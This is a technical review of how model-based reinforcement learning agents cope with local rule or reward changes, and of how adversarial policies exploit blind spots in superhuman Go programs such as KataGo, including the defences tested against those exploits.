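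| Method | Passed? | Main cause of failure |
|---|---|---|
| One-step model, updating random states | Yes | |
| One-step model, updating only the current state | No | Values outside the zone never change |
| Two-step model | No | Predictions assume the old policy |
| PlaNet and DreamerV2, keeping old data | No | Old rewards distort the model |
| PlaNet and DreamerV2, deleting old data | No | The model forgets everything outside the zone |
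| Adaptive linear Dyna | Yes | |
| Neural-network Dyna | No | Old data or forgetting |

PlaNet is a planner, while DreamerV2 uses its model only to train a policy. Wan and colleagues tested both on a simulated two-part arm that had to reach one of two targets, using images as input. Neither agent recovered if it kept the old data, even when it could train everywhere again.

Wan and colleagues also offer a partial explanation for MuZero's result. MuZero stores its past games with the values its search estimated at the time, and it reuses those values when it later retrains its value network on the games. The stored games from outside the zone all date from before the change, so their estimates are still based on T1 being worth 4. Recomputing the estimates with the current model might help, but Wan and colleagues did not test this.

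A learned model can even make an agent do worse. On the grid, Sarsa(λ) earned more after the change than the two model-based methods that failed, because it kept going to T1 and collecting the reduced reward of 1. The other two had corrected only part of their models, which ruined their old plan without giving them a new one, so they mostly moved back and forth and earned nothing.

Dyna is a family of methods that train a value function on experience simulated by a learned model. The version that passed uses linear functions instead of neural networks, and its inputs are arranged so that learning about one state affects only a few others. It also plans from states the agent has visited, whereas an earlier linear version planned from artificial states and failed. It passed on Mountain Car even when half of the agent's actions had random effects. So the argument that learning a model helps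 agents adapt faster holds when the model is easy to correct for some states without affecting many others, and neural networks are not easy to correct this way.

### Stale data and forgetting

Agents like DreamerV2 keep their past experience in a replay buffer and train the model on random samples from it. After a change, the buffer contains contradictory data. A network that minimises squared error on such data predicts the average. If a share $p$ of its samples from T1 are old, it predicts a reward of

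$$4p + 1(1-p) = 1 + 3p$$

This stays above T2's reward of 2 until $p$ falls below one third. If we ignore distance, the agent therefore needs more than two new samples from T1 for every old one before T2 looks better.

Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, found that DreamerV2 with a large buffer predicted a reward of about 2.5 at T1, the value the formula gives if half of the samples are old.

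A smaller buffer discards old samples sooner to make room for new ones. But the agent is now stuck near T1, so samples from there gradually replace those from the rest of the environment. A neural network uses the same weights for many states, so training it on only one area changes its predictions elsewhere, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. With a small buffer, DreamerV2 correctly predicted a reward of about 1 at T1 but forgot the reward at T2.

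On a small grid, agents with the two largest buffers adapted at first and then got worse. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues attribute this to the removal of old samples, but the largest buffer kept all 1.8 million samples. By the end, though, five sixths of those samples came from the zone around T1, so samples from elsewhere made up a shrinking share of the model's training data.

### Forgetting only what is nearby

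Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues' solution is to delete only old samples that are close to the new one. Their local-forgetting buffer works in three stages:

- While the agent explores at random at the start of training, a neural network learns to place states close together if they are one action apart.
- When a new sample arrives, the buffer finds all the stored samples within a fixed distance of it.
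- If there are already enough samples in that neighbourhood, the buffer deletes the oldest one and adds the new one.

New experience at T1 therefore replaces old experience at T1 and keeps the samples from T2. PlaNet and DreamerV2 train on sequences of moves instead of single moves, so their version keeps the sequences and erases the outdated rewards.

With this buffer, a neural-network version of Dyna passed on Mountain Car and the small grid, and PlaNet and DreamerV2 passed on the simulated arm. DreamerV2 also passed when the targets moved between episodes. The buffer was also much smaller, with about 30,000 samples at the end on Mountain Car, compared with 4.5 million in the best ordinary buffer. Keeping a random selection of all past experience, a common remedy for forgetting, did not work because it keeps outdated samples along with useful ones.

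These tests only changed rewards. If a door is locked, two cells that were one step apart may now be far apart, and the buffer's estimate of which states are close will be wrong. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues say the distances would then have to be updated. They also chose environments that are easy to explore, and the arm needs only about 25 actions to reach a target.

### A separate model for each region

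In *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024), the agent groups states by their rewards and gives each group its own model and data. In every run it formed three groups, one for T1, one for T2 and one for everything else. Before the change, training takes equal numbers of samples from each group, so a group with a lot of data can't dominate training. When a classifier detects an unfamiliar reward in one group, the agent deletes that group's data and retrains only that group's model.

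Three complete models took three times as much memory and computing time as one. A second design uses a single network with a separate reward output for each group, and needs about as much of both as an ordinary agent. After a change, it retrains only the affected output.

Alver and colleagues also made the test harder in two ways:

| Version | Rewards at T1, before and after | Movement near T1 after the change |
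|---|---|---|
| LoCA | Exactly 4, then exactly 1 | Unchanged |
| LoCA1 | Random around 4, then around 1, with a spread of 0.5 | Unchanged |
| LoCA2 | As in LoCA1 | The agent slips with probability 0.2 |

In LoCA1 and LoCA2, the rewards at T2 and everywhere else are also noisy. Agents with partial models passed all three versions and adapted faster than agents with the local-forgetting buffer, according to the learning curves.

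LoCA2 is weaker evidence about changes in movement than it seems. In the single-network design, the published procedure freezes the part of the model that predicts movement, so the agent can't learn that the floor has become slippery. It can still pass because the best route from outside the zone leads to T2 and doesn't cross the slippery floor. The classifier checks for unfamiliar rewards, so it might not detect a locked door until the agent had failed to reach a reward, if at all.

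In all of the LoCA results, the change happens between phases of training, and agents get a lot of practice after it. In the local-forgetting experiments on Mountain Car, the second phase lasted 3 million steps. A pass means that an agent can eventually work out the consequences of a local change, not that it could do so within one game.

### Correcting an explicit rule

An agent that stores its model as a list of rules can change one rule without affecting the others. Balloch, Lin and colleagues (2022) built a test environment for such changes, described in *NovGrid*. It adds a rule change to a small grid world at a chosen episode, so these changes also come between games. They sort the changes by their effect on the best solution:

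- A barrier makes it longer, for example when a door that needed one key now needs two.
- A shortcut makes it shorter, for example when lava becomes harmless.
- A delta leaves its length the same, for example when a different key opens the door.

In *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty*, Balloch, Peng and colleagues (2023) used this environment to test WorldCloner, an agent that combines a neural-network policy with learned rules. Each rule describes the effect of an action in a range of situations. For example, a rule might be that using the yellow key in front of the locked door unlocks it.

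If an action has an unexpected effect, WorldCloner splits the rule's range to exclude that situation and adds a new rule for it. If a known effect occurs in a new situation, it widens the range of the existing rule. One observation is enough for either correction. However, WorldCloner stops learning after its original training and starts again only after repeated failed predictions (two in the experiments).

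WorldCloner uses its rules to simulate extra experience for retraining its policy, not to search before each move. The retraining mix is 60% real and 40% simulated experience. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a longer treatment of the same system, explains that the agent relies on its policy before a change and depends more on its rules afterwards.

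Balloch and colleagues compared WorldCloner with DreamerV2 and PPO, a model-free method that WorldCloner also uses to train its policy. The table shows how many real steps each agent took to reach 95% of its final performance after the change, averaged over three runs.

| Change | PPO (model-free) | DreamerV2 | WorldCloner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | 2,250,000 | 530,000 | 980,000 |
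| Lava becomes harmless | 139,000 | Never adapted | 83,000 |
| Lava becomes deadly | 2,080,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,070,000 |

WorldCloner recovered about twice as fast as PPO. DreamerV2 was as fast or faster when the old solution stopped working, though it needed hundreds of times as many policy updates. These are the clearest results in favour of learned models, but they come from only three runs, and both agents' results varied a lot between runs.

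WorldCloner also took surprisingly long to adapt for an agent that can correct a rule after one observation. On an empty grid, it learned nearly perfect rules from scratch in about 2,000 steps, so most of the delay probably came from retraining the policy and finding the new solution. A planner that searched with the corrected rules could skip the retraining, but after learning that the yellow key no longer works, it would still have to try the blue key to discover that it does.

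DreamerV2 never found the shortcut across the lava, even after 2.5 million steps. Its model still predicted that lava was deadly, so its policy avoided lava and never collected the evidence needed to correct the model. The old route still worked, so the agent had no need to look for another. PPO and WorldCloner found the shortcut because their policies were slightly random, but they took more than 25,000 steps to start responding. Even an agent that can correct its model instantly has to visit the places where the model is wrong before it can benefit.

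### Game rules written as code

Language models can write a game's rules as a program, which a planner can then use as its simulator. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a description of a game and records of a few games played at random. The model wrote Python functions that list the legal moves, apply a move and score the result. Every recorded move became a test of the code, and the language model revised the program until the code passed all the tests or the model ran out of attempts. Monte Carlo tree search then used the program to choose moves.

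This planner matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong language model at the time, in nine of ten games. Gemini chose its moves directly. Four of the games were new, so Gemini couldn't have seen them in training.

This approach is very attractive when someone announces the change, because they can describe the new rules and the planner gets a new simulator without retraining. The language model can also write a new function for judging positions, which avoids relying on an outdated value network. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to smaller language models and notes that search can start immediately if the code is correct.

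But the usual tests don't guarantee that it is. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reproduced the advantage over direct play in tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, but also showed that code can predict random games perfectly and still be inadequate for playing well. Rare rules are a particular risk. If a rule matters on one in a thousand random moves, a record of 500 such moves has about a 61% chance of missing it. A strong player may run into that rule far more often, especially if the planner finds a move that looks good only because the code omits the rule.

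Lehrach and colleagues write the code before play starts and don't revise it during the game, though they mention that this is possible. WorldCoder, an earlier system, does revise its code during play. According to *CASSANDRA* (2026), it does so when even one observation contradicts the program or when it can't find a plan that reaches the goal. However, WorldCoder assumes that the game has no randomness.

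*Memento 3* (2026) describes an agent that keeps a rulebook in ordinary language alongside the program. When an observation contradicts a rule, the language model revises the rulebook, rewrites the program to match, and checks it against the full record so far. The language model's weights never change.

That check against stored observations makes sense for an agent discovering unfamiliar but fixed rules. After a rule change, it could cause trouble, because no fixed rule fits the observations from both before and after the change. WorldCoder has the same weakness, since it also compares its program with stored observations. Like a neural network with a replay buffer, these agents would need to discard the outdated observations and keep the rest.

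None of these code-based systems has a published recovery time that can be compared with WorldCloner's. They have mostly been compared with language models that choose moves directly, rather than with model-free agents that retrain after a change.

*Code over Words* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studies changes within a single game. It uses the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, where the rules are written on blocks that the player can push. Breaking up the sentence "wall is stop", for example, lets the player walk through walls. Some of the paper's levels require the player to change a rule and later change it back.

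This is hard for language models because they rely on the usual meanings of words. Xu and colleagues scored each model by taking the probability it gave to the move that followed from the current rules and subtracting the probability it gave to the move that ordinary meanings would suggest. When they described the situation in plain language, the largest Llama 3 model, with 70 billion parameters, scored −0.18, worse than the 8-billion-parameter version. When they expressed the rules as code, the large model scored +0.29.

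They then trained language models on pairs of identical boards with opposite rules, so that the board's appearance didn't indicate which program was right. Whenever the rules change during play, the agent writes a new program in a single attempt and searches with it. It doesn't need failed moves to correct its model, because the current rules are always visible on the board.

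## How does an adaptive opponent beat a superhuman planner?

An adaptive opponent can beat a superhuman planner even if the opponent plays so poorly that most amateurs can beat it. It practises against a copy of the planner until it finds positions that the planner's value network evaluates very inaccurately, then steers real games into them. This works even though the rules don't change and the planner's simulator is correct throughout.

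*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023) describes the best-documented case, an attack on the Go program KataGo. The first version, from November 2022, contained a simple exploit that works only if KataGo searches very little. Later versions added one that works against almost any amount of search. Both exploits targeted the network b40c256-s11840935168, which has 40 blocks of layers and had trained for 11.8 billion steps. It was KataGo's strongest reliably rated network at the time, and it predates December 2022, when KataGo's training began to include positions from the attack.

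Without search, this network plays about as well as a weak professional. Wang and colleagues estimate that it passes the best humans at around 128 visits per move, and that at 512 visits it is over 600 Elo points ahead of them.

### What the attacker can do

The adversary plays as KataGo's opponent. It can place stones or pass, as the rules allow, but can't otherwise alter the board or the input KataGo receives. The attack assumes that KataGo stays fixed, so it doesn't learn from its losses, and that the attacker can query its network. The attacker can enter any position and get the network's move probabilities and its estimate of who will win, without seeing the weights. Anyone who can run a copy of the program can do this.

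A high win rate alone wouldn't prove that KataGo has a specific weakness, since a better Go player would also beat it. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for a loop in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats strong humans, and weak humans beat the adversary. They also tracked how much computing they used, because anyone could beat KataGo by training a similar program for longer.

### Training against the victim

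In AlphaZero's self-play, both sides learn, and the network learns to beat an opponent like itself. The adversary instead plays all its training games against a frozen victim, whose network doesn't change, and learns only from its own turns. In effect, it learns an approximate best response to that victim.

The adversary also searches before each move, with 600 visits. An ordinary tree search would wrongly assume that the victim always finds the best reply. It would therefore abandon a trap that fails against one particular reply, even if the victim's network would play that reply only 2% of the time and the trap would work the other 98%.

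Adversarial MCTS fixes this by treating the two players' turns differently:

- At the adversary's turns, the search picks moves with the usual PUCT formula, using the adversary's own networks.
- At the victim's turns, it asks the victim's network for move probabilities and draws a move at random from them.
- When it averages values, it counts only positions where the adversary is to move, along with finished games. This makes sense because the adversary's value network has trained only on its own turns.

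This method models the victim perfectly if the victim doesn't search, but underestimates one that does. A more accurate version runs the victim's whole search at each of its simulated turns. Against a victim that searches with 4,096 visits per move, this could take about 2.5 million network evaluations for a single move, so most of the experiments used the faster version.

An adversary that starts from random weights would learn little by losing every game to KataGo, so Wang and colleagues trained it against increasingly strong victims. For the main attack, the first victim was a small network from early in KataGo's training, playing without search. Whenever the adversary won more than half its games, it moved on to a later network. After it reached the strongest network, they raised the victim's search in stages to 131,072 visits, and the adversary had to win 75% of its games to advance.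 KataGo's training method also helps a losing player learn, because the network is trained to predict details such as who ends up owning each point on the board.

### The early pass

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Adjacent stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. The game ends when both players pass in a row, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

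At the end of a game, human players normally agree which stones are dead, meaning they couldn't avoid capture if play continued, and remove them before counting. The computer rules in these tests have no such discussion, and they clear away dead stones automatically only where the group around them is completely safe from capture. A player scores for their stones and for empty areas that touch only their stones. An empty area that touches both colours counts for nobody.

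The first adversary secures one corner and scatters stones over the rest of the board. To a human, the scattered stones look dead and KataGo appears to be winning easily. KataGo seems to evaluate the position the same way and passes. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game, and the scattered stones prevent most of KataGo's territory from counting toward its score.

This adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games (99.9%) against KataGo playing without search. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games. After its last move on the board, it predicted a win by 135 points on average, but it was one pass away from losing by 86. The adversary's value network predicted the final scores to within about 2 points, so a neural network can learn to judge these positions. Wang and colleagues suggest that KataGo misjudged them because its self-play games had never included positions like these.

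KataGo needs only a little search to defeat this exploit. With 8 visits per move, it lost only 15% of games to the standard adversary, although an adversary that accurately modelled KataGo's search still won 88%. At 32 visits, neither adversary could beat it.

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, object that the adversary wins only because of the scoring rules, and would lose if the players removed dead stones before scoring. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained under these rules and that they had set it to play by them, with its optional features for human-style play turned off. So KataGo made a real mistake in the game it was playing, but the exploit is little evidence of a weakness in Go as people play it.

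A simple patch removes the exploit by forbidding KataGo to pass while it still has legal moves outside its own safe territory. The patched program won all 1,000 games against the first adversary. It was almost as strong as the original KataGo, winning 461 of 1,000 games against it when both used 2,048 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the patched version.

### The encircled group

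The second adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. The ring is called a cyclic group because it connects back to itself. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it can no longer be saved.

*Game analysis*, by FAR AI, the research organisation where several members of the team worked, describes one game against the patched KataGo with 1,600 visits. The adversary opens badly, and by move 9 KataGo estimates its own chance of winning at over 90%. At move 20, the adversary starts a small square group in one quarter of the board that looks dead. KataGo builds around it, which forms the ring. From move 74, the adversary encloses the ring from outside over more than a hundred moves. KataGo could save its stones with an easy move at any time before move 189 and then win by a huge margin, but it plays elsewhere and loses by 83.5 points.

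According to the analysis, even someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found the saving move.

The table shows the results for both exploits. "Patched" means the version that can't pass early.

| Exploit | KataGo's visits per move | KataGo version | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early pass | No search | Original | 1,048 | 99.9% |
| Cyclic group | No search | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
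| Cyclic group | 4,096 | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Cyclic group | 4,096 | Original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Cyclic group | 1 million | Original | 50 | 82% |
| Cyclic group | 10 million | Original | 50 | 72% |

The last two figures are rough because they come from only 50 games each. The true win rate at 10 million visits could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 83%, so the last tenfold increase in search may not have helped. Those games also ran 1,024 search threads at once, which tends to make a program play slightly worse for a given number of visits. A search of 10 million visits takes more than an hour per move on good home hardware.

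The adversary itself gains nothing from searching more than 600 visits. Its strategy doesn't depend on looking further ahead than KataGo.

### The cost of finding it

Training the second adversary took about 2,200 days of computing on a single V100 graphics processor, or 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. Much of that was for running the victim's searches. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computing, won 94% of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits. Finding the first exploit took far less, at 0.13% of KataGo's computing.

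These adversaries adapt before the match. The one that found the cyclic exploit trained for about a million games. An opponent meeting KataGo for the first time in a tournament could not have discovered it during play. But once someone has found the exploit, others can use it without training or access to the network.

### Amateurs, experts and other programs

The adversary plays Go badly. FAR AI's *Human games* shows an amateur from the team beating it by 65.5 points as White and 36.5 points as Black. The adversary was at some disadvantage in these games because its search still used KataGo's network to predict the human's replies. It also played poorly in public, ranking at around 17 kyu, a novice level, on the Go server KGS, where it played over 2,300 games in a month.

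The adversary trained against KataGo also won some games against other programs without further training. It beat Leela Zero in 8 of 132 games (6.1%) and ELF OpenGo in 5 of 142 (3.5%), with both programs searching enough to play at a superhuman level. Its search still simulated KataGo, so it often mispredicted these opponents' replies. Even a few wins are informative, because the adversary plays at a novice level and a novice should never beat these programs.

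Humans can use the exploit much more reliably. Kellin Pelrine, an expert player on the team, learned it from the adversary's game records and then played without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo-based program available on KGS. He also beat it after giving it nine free stones at the start, though a human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero with 100,000 visits per move too, and other players have since used the exploit against ELF OpenGo, Sai and the Chinese program FineArt.

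Humans also carry out the attack differently. According to a comment on *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes*, humans usually close off every escape once they have a winning position, while the trained adversary often leaves escapes that the victim would take if it noticed the danger.

### Why search did not save KataGo

KataGo's search uses the correct rules, so it detects the capture as soon as a simulated game reaches it. Until then, it relies on the value network, which rates the doomed ring as safe. Simulations that stop before the capture all have the same kind of error, so averaging them can't remove it. The same problem occurred in the maze with the locked corridor, but there a rule change had made the value network wrong, while KataGo's network was wrong about this rare kind of position from the start.

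KataGo's win estimates fit this account, as its search found the capture at some turns and missed it at others. In one game that FAR AI analysed, KataGo had 4,096 visits and lost its ring at move 273. Its estimated chance of winning was 91% at move 248 and less than 1% at its next turn. The estimate was above 99% at move 254, fell below 1% at move 266, returned to 99% at move 268 and dropped below 1% for good at move 272.

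More search helps when the capture is close. Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits, found the last position in each where it could still have won, and had it search those positions again with more visits. KataGo preferred a winning move in two of the ten positions at 5,000 visits, five at 50,000, seven at 250,000 and eight at 500,000.

Those games came from an earlier adversary that had trained against victims with at most 256 visits. The finished adversary had faced much deeper searches and had learned to set longer traps. In games it won against KataGo with 10 million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win, compared with 6.4 moves for the earlier adversary.

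A rough calculation shows why two extra moves can make a capture much harder for KataGo to find. Its search has to simulate the opponent making the capture, but the prior policy gives the attacking moves little weight because attacking a safe-looking group seems pointless. If all the opponent's moves look equally bad, the PUCT formula divides visits roughly in proportion to the prior. Suppose each attacking move gets 2%, and KataGo's simulated replies never save the group. A capture that takes three attacking moves then appears in about one simulation in 125,000, and one that takes four appears in about one in 6 million. If each move gets only 0.5%, the four-move capture appears in about one simulation in 1.6 billion.

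These percentages are invented, but the real search has a similar limit. Wang and colleagues took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits and gave it 1 billion visits to find a winning move. KataGo chose a losing move in all five.

The adversary's win rate fell from 100% without search to 72% at 10 million visits, but search may not have improved KataGo's judgement as much as that fall suggests. The adversary predicts its victim's moves as if the victim didn't search, so its predictions are less accurate against a victim that searches deeply. KataGo might also build fewer rings when it searches more, without getting better at judging them. The ten-position test avoids both problems, though it is small and an expert chose the positions by hand.

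The adversary's own errors account for a good part of that fall. It lost nine of its 50 games against KataGo with 1 million visits, but in five of them it made a mistake after reaching a winning position. It found the right move in all five positions when it also simulated the victim's search, although one of them needed 100,000 simulated visits per victim turn. Winning those five games would have raised its win rate from 82% to 92%.

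### Why the network misjudges the ring

The evidence that the ring itself causes the error is strong. Wang and colleagues changed one or two stones in a position so that the ring no longer closed, without changing which groups lived or died, the best move or who was ahead. Many KataGo networks evaluated the two positions completely differently. Inside the network, a few channels in layer 26 reacted strongly to whether the ring was closed. The same channels had changed in a later KataGo network trained on cyclic positions. This suggests that the error shows up in layer 26, but it may begin in an earlier layer.

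How the network goes wrong is still unconfirmed, but David Wu, who created KataGo, proposes a theory in a comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer passes information mainly between neighbouring points of the board. To count the liberties of a long group, the network could learn to pass a running total from stone to stone, adding new liberties along the way. This works if the group has ends, but in a ring the total can go around repeatedly, with the same liberties added each time. A ring with 5 liberties would appear to have 10 after two laps and 15 after three, so it would look very safe just as it was about to be captured.

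Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than one in a thousand normal games, so self-play does little to teach the network a better method. He was over 70% confident in the general explanation. It accounts well for the effect of breaking the ring, but nobody has found the faulty counting procedure inside the network.

Other Go programs make the same misjudgement as KataGo. In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu says he had tested ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero a couple of years earlier and found that they had great trouble with cyclic groups. At least one expert therefore knew of the weakness, but no one had shown that an opponent could reliably produce these positions and win with them.

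Convolution may not be the whole cause, because FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the same adversary won 2.5% of its games against a Go program built on a transformer, a different kind of network. Lack of practice with rings could affect both kinds of network.

### An earlier attack on AlphaZero

Timbers and colleagues (2022) used a similar method to train an approximate best response to AlphaZero in Go. At AlphaZero's turns, the attacker's search also uses AlphaZero's prior policy without simulating AlphaZero's own search. In the actual games, AlphaZero used up to 800 simulations per move.

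When the attacker trained against the full 800 simulations from the start, it won about 20% of games against one version of AlphaZero and 40% against another. The first version won only 23% of its games against the second, so the stronger player was easier to exploit, as with the poker programs.

The attack became much stronger when the attacker trained on a curriculum, first facing AlphaZero with one simulation, then with 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800. Timbers and colleagues report that this raised the attacker's win rate to around 90%. Wang and colleagues, working from Timbers and colleagues' training curves, put the win rate at 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero with 800 simulations.

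The KataGo result is more significant than the AlphaZero one, mainly because KataGo was the stronger program. The AlphaZero copy is private and has no record of games against humans. Wang and colleagues compared it indirectly with other programs and estimate that, with 800 simulations, it plays somewhere between the level of the world's top 300 humans and slightly above the best. Their own attack beat a program well beyond human level, and they identified the mistake it exploits. Still, two teams exploited two separately trained planners with much the same method, so the problem is unlikely to come from something peculiar to KataGo's training.

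### Adding stones to the board

Lan and colleagues attacked Go programs in individual positions instead of playing whole games. They searched recorded games for positions where adding one or two meaningless stones would make a program blunder. A stone counted as meaningless if playing it was worth no more than passing, according to KataGo with 800 simulations. The added stones also had to leave the winning chances almost unchanged.

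They looked for two kinds of error. In one, the program misjudged its winning chances by at least 50 percentage points. In the other, it chose a move that lowered its true chances by at least that much. The table shows how often they succeeded against KataGo by adding two stones to positions from 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Wrong estimate | Losing move |
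|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 95% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 89% | 100% |
| 50 | 58% | 68% |

These percentages overstate the program's fragility. An attack on a game counted as successful if a single position in it led to an error, and each game had about 600,000 altered positions to try. With only one added stone and 50 simulations, the share of games in which an attack caused a losing move fell to 21%, or four games. The tests also stopped at 50 simulations, well below the 4,096 visits at which the cyclic exploit still won over 95% of games.

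Three amateur players checked a sample of the results and quickly confirmed that 90% of the added stones were meaningless. They recognized the program's chosen move as a mistake in every case when it played without search, but in only 70% of cases when it used search. Search therefore made errors less frequent and the remaining ones harder to recognize.

Wang and colleagues object that the positions are unrealistic. KataGo's network takes the recent moves as input as well as the board, and the altered history implies that KataGo had just played a pointless stone. An attacker who could force its opponent's moves would also have easier ways to win, such as making it resign.

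One of Lan and colleagues' findings supports this objection. They noticed that the programs relied heavily on the last move, so they averaged the network's suggestions over two orderings of the recent moves. Without search, this lowered the success rate for losing moves from 84% to 58% with one added stone and from 100% to 89% with two. Part of the effect therefore came from the artificial history, although most of the attacks still worked.

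Lan and colleagues show that KataGo's networks can misjudge positions very close to ones they handle correctly, but they acknowledge that they had no systematic way to steer a program into such positions during a game. The cyclic adversary does this with ordinary moves. Its wins don't depend on how the players score dead stones, because it captures the ring.

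## Can more search or further training remove the weakness?

More search and further training both make KataGo harder to beat, but neither has removed its weakness with rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024): training on ring positions, repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different kind of neural network. They then used Wang and colleagues' method to train new adversaries against each defended program, and found a winning strategy every time.

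The table shows the main results. The last column gives the adversary's training compute as a share of its victim's. The adversary's total includes the compute used to train any earlier adversary it started from.

| Defence | New adversary | Victim's visits per move | Adversary's wins | Share of victim's computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, up to December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
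| Ring positions, up to December 2023 | Narrow ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Ring positions, up to December 2023 | Narrow ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Ring positions, up to May 2024 | Large ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Ring positions, up to May 2024 | Large ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Ninth-round | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Ninth-round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Bamboo-joint | 512 | 81% | 5% |
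| Nine rounds | Early-passing | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| Transformer | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

### Training on ring positions

David Wu, KataGo's creator, had already started on the first defence. Since December 2022, some of KataGo's self-play games have begun from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. Their share rose from 0.08% to a few tenths of a percent as online players found more rings that KataGo misjudged. After a year of this training, the original adversary could no longer win.

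Tseng and colleagues trained two new adversaries against the network from December 2023. One still captured rings, but it built almost the same shape inside the ring in every game. The researchers suspect that the extra training had stopped many other versions of the attack from working.

The other adversary gets KataGo to give away two stones in a spot where KataGo would normally capture one back, an exploit that doesn't involve rings. The recapture is illegal here because Go's superko rule forbids any move that recreates an earlier board position. One of the adversary's dead groups then comes back to life. Giving away the stones would gain KataGo nothing even if the recapture were legal. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network has an input that marks the moves the rule forbids. The rule very rarely matters in ordinary games, which may be why the network handles it badly.

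In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the gift attack won none of 200 games, down from a 91% win rate, and the narrow-ring attack's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary against the May network, this time one that builds a larger, oblong ring. They started from an existing cyclic adversary and needed only 293 more days of computing on a V100 graphics processor, less than 1% of the computing used to train the May network. Even when KataGo used 65,536 visits, the new adversary won 56% of games against the May network and 35% against the December network. KataGo had therefore been vulnerable to large rings all along, and more than a year of training with other rings had not fixed this.

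### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's training responded to attacks after people found them. Tseng and colleagues tried to get ahead of the attackers by repeating a cycle of attack and defense nine times. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary until KataGo's results stopped improving, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength.

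Defending against known attacks took relatively little compute. The nine rounds of defence used 282 GPU-days in total, while the nine rounds of attack used 5,114, or 18 times as much. After each round, KataGo could usually beat all the earlier adversaries with as few as 16 visits. But it rarely won every game against them, even though they play Go badly.

The ninth adversary came after the last round of defence and won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. It had an advantage because it had trained against KataGo in every round, so Tseng and colleagues also trained two adversaries against only the final version.

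The first of these started from an early version of Wang and colleagues' adversary that had not yet discovered rings. It still found a ring attack, and won 81% of games at 512 visits with less than 5% of the victim's computing. Its rings contain bamboo joints, which are two pairs of stones with a two-point gap between them. These connections are normally strong because if the opponent plays at one point in the gap, the defender can play at the other. The adversary threatens to cut one of the joints, KataGo connects it, and the adversary captures the whole ring on its next move. KataGo could have saved the ring by capturing one of the many loose stones around it instead.

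The second adversary passes on its first few turns before building a ring, and it won 91% of games at 512 visits.

Both adversaries used 600 visits per move, slightly more than their victim, but this doesn't explain their success, because they still won more than half their games with only 64.

However, both attacks almost stopped working against deeper search. At 4,096 visits, the bamboo-joint adversary won 4% of games and the early-passing one 5%. The nine rounds therefore gave KataGo some protection. They also made it slightly weaker, by about 107 Elo points at 4,096 visits, but it was still far above human level.

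The protection may be weaker than those low figures suggest. Wang and colleagues' original adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. An adversary that seems stuck could do the same with more training. The ninth-round adversary's results also show that the final version of KataGo has weaknesses that remain even with deep search.

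### A different kind of network

Wu theorises that the weakness comes from KataGo's convolutional network, which passes information mainly between neighbouring points. Each layer of a transformer can pass information directly between any two parts of the board. If convolution caused the weakness, a transformer should avoid it.

Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer to play Go from scratch by self-play. They estimate that it reaches the level of the best humans at about 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. But when they retrained the original cyclic adversary against it, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

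This attack used several times more compute than training its victim did. The transformer had trained for only 563 GPU-days, compared with tens of thousands for the KataGo networks. The result shows that a transformer can have the weakness, but not that the weakness is easy to find.

The transformer had only 16 layers, which may be too few to follow a long ring around the board. Tseng and colleagues tested this with a ring on an 11-by-11 board, where the distances are shorter. Black was winning, but with 512 visits the program gave White an 80% chance of winning. After they swapped one stone to break the ring, it correctly gave White less than 2%. With 2,048 visits, it also judged the unbroken ring correctly. Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

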